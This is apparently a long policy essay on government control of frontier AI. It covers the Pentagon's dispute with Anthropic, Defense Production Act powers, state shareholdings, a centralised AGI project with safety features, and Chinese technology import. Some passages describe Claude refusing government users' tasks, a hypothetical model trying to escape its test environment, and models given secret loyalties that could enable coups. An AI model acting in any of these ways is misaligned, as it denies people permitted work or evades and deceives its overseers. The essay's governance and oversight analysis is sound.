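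The different wording of the two statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the Washington majority found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term they considered essential. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also relied on instances of Claude refusing tasks from government users. The refusals described in the California record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix them.

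The appeals court's reading fits the word "manipulate", but it covers every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could now threaten any of them with the same designation over a disagreement about terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made this objection in her dissent, arguing that Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

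The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government by arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. That is true, but the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before using it, and it can keep a second supplier ready. Together, these precautions would address most of the risk without a ban on contractors.

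On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it. News reports in April suggested that even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

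### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. The Act dates from 1950 and Congress must periodically renew it. At the time of the ultimatum, it was in force through September 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several powers under the Act that differ greatly in how far they let the government intervene in a company.

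The mildest power is to demand information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require developers to report on safety tests and model weights, among other things. A priority order goes further by requiring a developer to run the government's work first when it lacks the computing capacity to serve all its customers. The Pentagon routinely uses such orders, including for software, and few lawyers would question one for access to a model already on sale.

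The act also lets the President require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. In principle, these powers could cover chips and data centres as well as models. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise barely used that power since the 1950s, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

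Another part of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to tackle bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. It might also help AI developers that want to coordinate on safety, because it gives participants some protection from antitrust law.

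### Changing the terms or changing the model

Lawyers disagree about how the act would apply to a demand for Claude without its usage restrictions. The government could argue that it wants an existing product on different terms, since the weights would stay the same. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, although the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language on allocation slightly favours the government, but cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side has an easy case.

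An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets them order products that a company does not ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly. The government has one good textual argument, since the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

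The nearest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this in one of those cases, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law. The First Amendment might also protect a company from forced retraining if the way it trains a model expresses its own views, a question the Supreme Court has not settled. The administration had promised to deregulate, but Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) think that even its threat to compel a redesign was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

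Disobeying such an order is a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and immediately challenge it in court. Courts can sometimes suspend an order within days. But the government may not need to win in court, since most companies would rather negotiate than litigate. By the time of the ultimatum to Anthropic, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

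### Paying for what the state takes

The government might instead demand the weights and retrain the model with its own staff. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so unpublished weights probably do too.

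A US administration that wanted to seize an AI company would need a law that allowed it, as well as the money to compensate the owners. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

Buying all of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion would cost more than half of the record $1.5 trillion defence budget that the administration has requested. A copy of a model's weights is much harder to price. The developer would still have its own copy and could go on selling access, so it might lose little if the government kept the model secret, but it could lose most of the model's value if the government's copy leaked.

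Governments usually don't have to compensate a developer for a rule that only delays a model's release, even if the rule costs the developer a great deal. This gives officials a strong financial reason to regulate a company before they consider taking it over.

### Shares with and without a say

The government can also become a shareholder by agreement. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat, governance rights or special right to information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* puts the stake's value in April 2026 at $36 billion.

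A government that is a passive shareholder can still influence a company through its other powers. Days before the Intel deal, Trump called on the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* quotes an Intel shareholder who thought it set "a bad precedent" if a president could get 10% of a company by threatening its chief executive. The threat worked because of the powers of the presidency, which Trump had before the government owned any Intel shares.

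By late 2026 the US government had stakes in 41 companies, many of them in minerals, chips or nuclear energy, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. On 1 December Semafor reported that Trump was seriously considering a stake in Nvidia, though he had not raised it with the company. It is unclear how he would get one, because Nvidia received no grants comparable to Intel's that the government could convert into shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out the idea in 2025 because Nvidia did not need financial support, and Trump has worried that owning its shares could expose the government to charges of insider trading.

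The government has reportedly been offered 5% of OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan for 50% public ownership of AI developers. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, nearly five times what the government paid for its Intel shares. But a 5% shareholder cannot stop the release of a model unless it negotiates the power to do so. With a 50% stake, worth about $426 billion, the government could block any decision that needed a majority of votes, and would probably have practical control if small investors held the rest.

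A golden share can give a government a veto over company decisions, even if the government paid nothing for it. In June 2025 the US government received one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share allows the President to block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or moving production abroad. That September US Steel dropped a plan to stop work at an Illinois plant, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary warned that Trump would use his veto.

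Chinese golden shares usually give the state influence through a board seat. In 2021 a state-controlled investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. State investors have taken similar 1% holdings in units of Weibo and Alibaba. These arrangements seem to be mainly about online content. But ByteDance and Alibaba also build some of China's best AI models, and a director is well placed to learn which models a company is training.

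The table shows what each arrangement would let a government do at a frontier developer.

| Arrangement | Training | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | No say, unless the government orders a special model | No say over versions for other customers | Sets terms for the government's own use, and can forbid the supplier to disable or alter its copy |
| Golden share | Can veto a training run if the agreement covers it | Can veto a release if the agreement covers it | Can veto named uses or customers, but cannot order the company to serve anyone |
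| Minority stake of 5–10% | None if passive; otherwise a vote on directors, who decide | None if passive; otherwise a vote on directors, who decide | None beyond any separate contract |
| Majority stake | Can choose directors who will start, stop or change training | Can choose directors who will release or withhold a model | Can choose directors who will change the usage policy, subject to existing contracts |

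A golden share with a veto over releases would give a government much the same power as licensing, but only over one company. It would also survive changes in ownership better than an ordinary stake. If the company issued 10% more shares, a 5% holding would shrink to about 4.5%, but the veto would stay the same. The weakness of a golden share is that it covers only decisions listed in advance. A veto over public releases, for example, would not cover use inside the company.

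### The state as owner and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government that owns shares in some companies has a financial interest in firms it should regulate impartially. This conflict would be especially sharp with Nvidia, because the government decides which Nvidia chips may be exported to China. If the government owned Nvidia shares, each export licence it granted would raise their value, and a prosecution for smuggling would lower it.

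The same problem would affect decisions about dangerous models. Suppose holding back an unsafe model would reduce the value of a developer valued at $852 billion by 10%. A government that owned 5% of the developer would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and one that owned half would lose $42.6 billion. Officials might still hold the model back, but they would have to explain the loss to a Congress that was counting on the money.

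A large state shareholding in OpenAI would give officials a reason to prefer it to its rivals. Corporation tax gives them no such reason, although defenders of state shareholdings can fairly reply that it already gives the government a financial interest in every profitable company it regulates. A government with a large holding might give OpenAI the best contracts or go easy on its safety tests, and private investors might expect a rescue if the company failed. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute told Quartz that governments which have put money into a struggling company tend to give it more.

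A government that both owns shares in an AI developer and regulates it could reduce the conflict of interest by putting the shares in an independent fund with no votes and no contact with regulators. The shares would then give the government no control over the developer. To hold back a dangerous model, it would need a licensing law or a golden share, and it could have had either without buying the company.

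Thierer objects more broadly that state control would politicise AI and slow innovation. The political risk seems real. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the act was going to projects with Republican support, most recently a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. But politicians can favour some companies over others without state ownership. Anthropic had no government shareholder when Trump banned its products. Nor did Nvidia in November, when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump personally intervened.

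The evidence on innovation is thinner. Intel's share price has risen sharply since the government invested, but the AI boom probably explains much of the rise, and the credit agency Fitch thought the deal did little to address weak demand for the company's chips. Because the government's stake is passive, it is also weak evidence of what would happen if officials ran a laboratory.

### The case for public ownership

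For those who share Ackerman's view of AI as a weapon, the main argument for public ownership is accountability. A private board answers to investors, and voters cannot remove it if it takes reckless risks. Hegseth, whose politics are opposed to Ackerman's, made a similar argument when he complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to decide how the military could fight.

The state may be a more dangerous owner than private shareholders. In its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted to remove the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government had owned 51% of Anthropic, it could have appointed directors who dropped both limits. The company would then not have refused, and there would probably have been no lawsuit. Supporters of public ownership can answer that Congress could write such limits into the law that set up a public company, but Congress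 could also impose them on private companies and has not yet done so.

The economic case for public ownership is stronger. If AI makes a few companies enormously valuable while many people lose work, shares would give the public part of the gain. A tax on profits could do this too, but it raises little while companies spend everything they earn on new data centres. Shares rise in value as soon as investors expect later profits, as with the government's paper gain of $27 billion on Intel. The shares do not need to carry votes for this purpose, though, and a government that seized shares rather than negotiating for them or buying them would face claims for compensation.

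Majority ownership of one laboratory would leave the number of frontier AI developers unchanged. A government with majority ownership of several could tell them to share safety research, take turns at large training runs or stop competing altogether. A government that went that far would be close to running a single national project.

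## A single government-run project

The most centralised form of state direction is a single national project that trains all of a country's frontier models. Companies could build the models under contract, without government ownership of the project, as long as officials decided what to train and nobody else in the country could train anything comparable. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the idea as gaining influence in American politics, though it had not yet changed policy much.

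### How a state could concentrate development

The project would need most of the country's compute. Officials could rent large data centres, claim new chips before companies received them, or build their own clusters. Chips spread across many sites are hard to use for a single training run, so the project would probably also need new buildings and power.

A government-run project would also need the companies' researchers. The government could hire them directly or through contracts with their employers, but it could hardly force them to do good work. Strict security clearances would exclude many of those born abroad, and Katzke and Futerman add that intense surveillance may put off the best people.

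The project could protect the weights by keeping them on computers with no outside connection. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

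Someone would then have to decide who could use the finished model. The project might sell access to everyone, or keep its best model for the government and leave the public with older ones.

The government would also have to stop large training runs elsewhere. It could ban them by law, or take enough of the compute to have much the same effect. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to allocate chips and data centres to the project. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

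Suppose a country has a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. The project gets 900,000 of them, and ten companies share the rest equally. If the project runs its chips together at the usual 40% efficiency, it could use about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations to train one model in 90 days. Each company could use about 3.1 × 10²⁵, or one-ninetieth as much. The companies would keep their owners, staff and products, but none of them could compete at the frontier.

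The restriction would weaken over time unless the government kept tightening it. A company with the same 10,000 chips could match the project's first model after about four years at the slowest rate of progress Barnett reports, and after just over one year at the fastest. Both estimates assume that outsiders learn the better methods, which a secret project would try to prevent. Allocating American chips would not restrict a developer training in China.

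### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features meant to make a centralised US AGI project safer if one happens. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

| Feature | What it would require | A precedent she cites |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability | CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence |
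| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer pauses need more senior approval | Toyota workers' power to stop the production line |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts have legal power to approve or refuse new training runs and uses | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team examines the project's safety practices, while another only estimates the risk | Special inspectors general for federal programmes |
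| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks foreign progress and plans for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an international AI agreement | Joint American and Soviet tests of seismic monitoring in 1988 |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI systems may accelerate or direct the project's research | OpenAI's abandoned plan to use AI for safety research |

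Several of these features would work together in an emergency. Suppose an engineer sees a half-trained model trying to break out of its test environment. She would tell a designated colleague, who has had no contact with the model and so cannot have been manipulated by it, and he would stop the run. Within the hour she would send a written justification to the auditors and risk monitors. If they found it credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it a few hours later. Training would resume only after the technical team had given the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

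The president could order a halt through the same colleague, who would be needed because a data centre with no outside connection cannot be switched off remotely. A spy could also use the power to pause a run, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

The board would also review each model before training, after the main stage of training, before staff used it, and before it got access to new systems or data. Each step would need a supermajority of the board. These reviews would cover the months of internal use that most American licensing proposals leave out.

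Hastings-Woodhouse based her proposals on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but she does not report how many people she interviewed, who they were or where they disagreed. Her paper is therefore useful as a design but provides little evidence that the design would work. The precedents support only parts of the design. CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, according to a declassified CIA account. An AI project could probably send warnings just as quickly, but its staff would first have to recognise that a model was dangerous.

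The safety cases are even harder. American nuclear regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a new model will escape human control. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing safety cases for much more advanced models may be impossible for some time, and that a project following her rules would then have to pause.

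Her hard limit on how much AI can accelerate research would also delay the project. She wants the limit because if AI systems made research thirty times faster, people might need to spend thirty times as many hours checking it. A government that had set up the project to beat China would be tempted to drop both rules.

### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies develop frontier AI together. He expects that almost no one else will be able to afford frontier training. If the trends he cites continue, the largest training run by 2030 might require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power.

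The partners would start with a pilot and invest more if it went well. They would then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce chips would give governments and companies a reason to join. Belfield thinks a partnership would be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful than a project run by one state or a few technology companies. He also expects it to be less adversarial and less open to misuse.

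The gain in legitimacy seems real, because an American president could dismiss an American board member but not an ally's representative. However, if all the data centres were in the United States, the allies could not stop a training run they objected to. To do so, they would need some of the chips on their own territory, or a share of the authority to use them. The claim that a partnership would be less adversarial is doubtful, because an alliance that pooled its compute and denied advanced chips to countries outside its rules would probably worry Beijing as much as an American project would.

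Belfield acknowledges that his scenario depends on ever larger training runs, and that better methods or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for it. Forethought, a research organisation, also considers joint development by governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but it published the series as unfinished work that it did not plan to continue.

### One project or several

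Supporters of a single project usually argue as follows:

1. Competing developers neglect safety in order to stay ahead of one another.
2. One project would have no domestic competitors, and pooling compute would extend its lead over foreign ones.
3. One well-funded project could protect its weights better than several companies could.
4. A single project would therefore have more time for safety work and be less likely to lose its weights to thieves.

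Opponents reply with an argument of their own:

1. Rival states would see a national project as a bid for military dominance and would speed up, steal or attack.
2. The project's leaders would control abilities that nobody else in the country could match.
3. Regulation could provide most of the safety and security benefits while leaving several developers in place.
4. A single project would therefore increase the danger of war and dictatorship for little gain.

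Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It describes the overall effect as very uncertain.

The case for fewer developers is strong if each one adds a separate chance of disaster. If five developers each had a 5% chance of building a model that escaped control, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%. That chance would be lower if they all relied on the same safety methods, since they would tend to fail together. But competition has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A single project would lose this scrutiny, and teams inside it might still race each other.

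Pooling compute gives a country extra time only if other countries don't respond. Suppose American companies would reach AGI twelve months before China, and pooling their compute would get them there six months sooner. A government that kept to the original date could spend those six months on safety. But if China pooled its own compute and also saved six months, the lead would still be twelve months and both countries would have less time to prepare. Forethought also thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competition might slow the American project down.

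A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, and spies and hackers might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to meet the same standard at their own expense. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure more than one project, but notes that its authors are not security experts. If the government can secure only one, the case for a single project becomes considerably stronger.

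### Rivalry between states

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main assumption behind an AI race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. To provide that advantage, the system would have to undermine an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia or China would then have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

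Better security does not remove this danger, because a rival that cannot steal the project's research may see an attack as the only way to avoid defeat. If the rival can steal the research, it can keep up, and the project loses its lead. The project could avoid both outcomes by staying secret, but its power use, chip orders and recruitment would make that very difficult.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think the United States and China would each rather hold back than race if the other did too. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back if *p* is above one-ninth.

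The numbers are only illustrative, and the trust required depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 9 and racing together were worth 5, both states would still do best if both held back, but each would need to be more than 83% sure that the other would do so. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a government rationally accepts a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one. They think verification could provide the missing trust, which is a good reason to develop it whether or not a country centralises.

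Their argument works best against people who want a national project to win a race. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy can reject the assumption of a decisive advantage, but then has less reason to want such a project. The argument is weaker against a project meant to slow development, because foreign inspectors would find one project easier to monitor than five companies, and its government could agree to a pause on behalf of the whole country.

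### Power in few hands

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous to a democracy if very few people could give it orders. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled it would have an advantage over everyone else in their own country, as well as over foreign armies. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse illegal orders. AI systems that did the same work would refuse only if their developers had trained them to.

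A single project would make it easier to seize power in this way. Without competitors, its leaders would have less reason to sell their best models and could keep the most powerful abilities to themselves. They could also give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group while it appeared to serve the public. As Forethought notes, fewer people outside the project would have the skills to discover this. The project would probably work closely with the president, so it would be a weaker check on the executive than several private companies.

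One reply is that a few companies already hold a great deal of this power. Hastings-Woodhouse makes this point, citing work on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. She leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals, although she wants the project to prepare for an attempted coup by its members. The reply is fair, but it supports stricter rules for companies at least as well as merging them.

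Designers could also limit the project's role, for example to the main training of each model and safety testing. The project would then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt them and sell them to the public. This would spread the benefits more widely, but the project could withdraw access whenever the government changed its mind, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling.

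Much of the disagreement is about whether dictatorship or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals seems more likely. The Forethought researchers put the risk of such a catastrophe below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for fewer developers. On present evidence, though, a single project looks like a poor first choice. A government could require several developers to get approval before training a much more capable model, and help all of them secure their weights. It could still merge them later if those measures failed, whereas a single project that had become very powerful would be hard to break up.

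### What exists in late 2026

The two American initiatives that sound most like a national AI project were not set up to train frontier models. One is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI in fields such as energy and materials. The order provides for models trained for scientific work, but it does not require the department to build a general-purpose rival to the companies' models, nor does it restrict what companies train. The mission pools some government compute, so a future administration could build on it.

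The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It coordinates policy and will not be an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It held its first formal meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members commissioned a study of AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems.

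The task force met on 3 December with six companies that had signed a pledge on AI controls with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. A committee of each company's board should meet by 31 January to review whether the company is keeping its promises. The Justice Department has its own task force, which coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

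These arrangements give officials more information about AI companies, but not the companies' chips, staff or weights, so the United States is still far from having a single project.

### Checks inside a project

If a government centralised frontier development, it would need checks that worked even when its own officials wanted to evade them. The most urgent is divided authority over the weights, to prevent one person or faction from copying a model, secretly retraining it or using it to take power. For example, the computers could require approval from two people, one appointed by the president and one by Congress, before anyone moved the weights or gave the model a major new task. The rule would have to cover use inside the project, because a conspirator could do a lot of damage without taking a copy outside.

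Outside evaluators would have to stop the project's leaders from hiding bad test results or secret loyalties. They would need access to the model, its training data and the records of its use, and the right to report directly to Congress. The project might hire most of the people qualified to do this work, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing board members from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Evaluators could come from the same groups, but the government would have to pay enough of them to keep working outside the project.

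Congress would need to prevent the executive from using the model against political opponents or concealing what the project could do. It could fund the project for one year at a time, require regular classified briefings, and forbid specific uses such as mass surveillance of Americans. An inspector general could investigate for Congress, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so the law would have to make dismissal much harder. Forethought doubts that any plan it has seen would restrain a project that already had enormous power. Congress should therefore put these checks in place before the project trains its most capable models.

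A rule for stopping would have to prevent leaders from explaining away dangerous results because of a deadline or news of foreign progress. It should specify in advance which results halt training, who can order a halt and what evidence would allow work to resume. Officials who won funding by promising to beat China would still find a long pause politically difficult, so Congress should write the rule into the law that creates the project.

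## How importing a technology and then making it at home works

A national project can pool only the equipment and skills that a country already has or can buy. A country that lacks an important technology may first import it, then learn to make it, and finally replace the foreign supplier. Chinese officials describe this staged technology import as four steps: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate.

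### The four stages

The main official statement is the State Council's *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*, whose English version translates digestion as "assimilation". Xinhua's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006) dates the program's publication to 9 February 2006. The program's central aim is "indigenous innovation", which includes original research, new combinations of existing technologies, and re-innovation based on imports.

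The State Council accepted that two decades of buying foreign equipment had raised the technical level of Chinese industry. But it warned that a country which imports without learning weakens its own research and falls further behind, and that in critical areas "core technologies cannot be purchased". It wanted to cut dependence on imported technology to 30% or less and raise research spending to at least 2.5% of GDP by 2020. A single figure for dependence is a poor measure of security of supply, because a country could make 90% of what it needs and still be unable to replace one essential part.

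| Stage | What enters | What domestic staff learn | What the state asks of the supplier | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce | Finished equipment, kits of parts, licences, visiting engineers | How to operate, repair and assemble it | A local partner and training | Local staff can assemble and run it without supervision |
| Digest | Drawings, machine tools, process instructions, often through a joint venture | How to make the parts, and why the design works | More local parts, and a local research centre | Domestic factories make most parts to the foreign design |
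| Absorb | The hardest components, and experienced recruits | How to change the design and fix its faults | Help in bringing local parts makers up to standard | Domestic engineers can alter the design without help |
| Re-innovate | Selected parts and ideas from many sources | How to design the next generation | Little, since the supplier is now a competitor | A domestic product replaces the import |

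The stages overlap in practice. A company may be redesigning the body of a machine while it still imports the motor.

Digestion is the easiest stage to skip, because a factory manager with a production target would rather buy another foreign machine than pay engineers to take the last one apart. The State Council therefore promised special funds for digestion and limits on "blind and duplicative" imports. It also wanted large construction projects to double as training grounds, and told government bodies to be the first buyers of major domestic high-tech equipment. Cao, Suttmeier and Simon noted in *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (2006) that China would have to balance these domestic efforts against its engagement with the rest of the world.

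### Why foreign suppliers agree

A foreign company that teaches a customer to make its product is training a competitor, so it needs a good reason to agree. China has usually offered access to its market in exchange for technology, a policy economists call quid pro quo. The foreign company typically had to form a joint venture, a new firm it owned with a Chinese partner.

*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) describes how China's rules on foreign investment changed. From 1995 an official catalogue sorted industries into encouraged, neutral, restricted and prohibited, and most activities in the restricted category required a joint venture. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it dropped this requirement for many industries and promised not to demand technology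 in return for market access.

Demands for technology then became less formal. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 report by the American Chamber of Commerce in China in which 21% of 434 companies, and 44% of those in aerospace, said they had faced pressure to transfer technology.

Suppliers find such demands hard to resist because a company that refuses may lose the market to a rival that accepts. Sharing the technology also does them less damage if the Chinese partner can use it only in China. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015) gives evidence for this limit from patents that Chinese and foreign companies owned jointly in China. In virtually every case, the foreign company alone held any linked patent abroad. General Motors could therefore share a car design with its partner SAIC without expecting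 SAIC to sell the same car in the United States. Patents do not stop know-how from leaking, though, and Prescott expected some of it to reach countries with weaker intellectual property protection.

Many foreign companies avoided partners once they could. Joint ventures fell from more than 60% of foreign direct investment in China in 1997 to about 20% in 2012, while the share of wholly foreign-owned companies rose to about three-quarters. NBER's *The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China* suggests that sole owners can protect their technology better.

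### High-speed trains

China went through the whole sequence unusually quickly with high-speed trains. In 2004 the Ministry of Railways invited bids for trains that could run at 200 kilometres an hour. Foreign companies had to bid with a Chinese manufacturer and transfer technology to it. Bombardier, Alstom and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki won orders that year. Siemens, which had asked for a higher price, lost the first round but won an order in 2005.

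Kawasaki's contract illustrates the stages. Of its 60 trains, three came complete from Japan and six came as kits. Kawasaki's Chinese partner, Sifang, built the other 51, or 85%, in Qingdao. The share of parts made in China was lower. The trains began carrying passengers in 2007.

In 2010 Sifang introduced a faster train, the CRH380A, which the ministry presented as a Chinese design. Kawasaki complained that the new trains were close to its own and that its contract allowed the technology to be used only in China. Chinese engineers replied that they had redesigned the nose, body and bogies (the frames that carry the wheels). Both sides were partly right, because re-innovation starts from someone else's design. The Fuxing trains, which entered service in 2017, drew much less on any single foreign model, although Chinese manufacturers still bought important parts such as bearings from abroad.

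China took about six years to get from the first contracts in 2004 to the CRH380A, and about thirteen to reach the Fuxing. But Chinese engineers had already built a prototype that reached 321 kilometres an hour in a 2002 test, though it was not reliable enough for regular service. They knew what they were missing, which probably made the foreign drawings much more useful.

### Aircraft engines

Commercial aircraft engines have been much harder. Large aircraft were among the 16 major projects in the 2006 plan, and the state-owned company COMAC later developed the C919 airliner. In 2009 COMAC chose an engine from CFM International, owned by GE of the United States and Safran of France. A Chinese company began work on an alternative, the CJ-1000A, at about the same time. The C919 entered passenger service in May 2023 with the CFM engine, and the CJ-1000A was still being tested in 2025.

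Because of the delay, COMAC still depended on imported engine technology in May 2025, when the US government suspended exports of some of it to the company during a trade dispute. The government lifted the restriction in July, too soon to show how well COMAC would cope with a long interruption.

Many aerospace companies reported Chinese pressure, so a lack of it is unlikely to explain the difference. Prescott adds that GE had put jet navigation technology into a Chinese joint venture. Engine makers guard their most valuable knowledge more closely, even from partners in friendly countries. When GE teamed up with its French partner in the 1970s, the US government agreed only on condition that GE build the engine's core in the United States and ship it to France.

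The core is also hard to copy from a finished engine. Its turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They withstand the heat because each blade is a single crystal with internal cooling and a protective coating. Engineers can measure a finished blade, but learning how to make one may take years of failed castings. Trains also have parts that are hard to make, but Chinese companies could buy most of them separately while they learned to make the rest.

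The buyer's position mattered as well. The railway ministry ran the trains, owned the track and could order hundreds of trains, so it could make four foreign suppliers compete and then guarantee a market for the domestic product. COMAC had very few engine makers to choose from, and its orders were only a small part of their business. COMAC also needs airlines to trust a new engine. The Chinese government can certify an engine for domestic use and tell state airlines to buy it, but that doesn't make the engine reliable. An engine failure can be catastrophic, and a domestic engine can build a safety record only after someone agrees to fly with it.

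### What Chinese carmakers learned from their partners

Cars provide the best measurements of learning, because foreign and domestic models compete in the same market. China made only 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978. American Motors formed the country's first car joint venture in 1983, and Volkswagen formed one in Shanghai the next year. Foreign carmakers used these ventures to avoid a tariff of around 250%. The ventures mostly assembled imported kits, so they transferred little technology.

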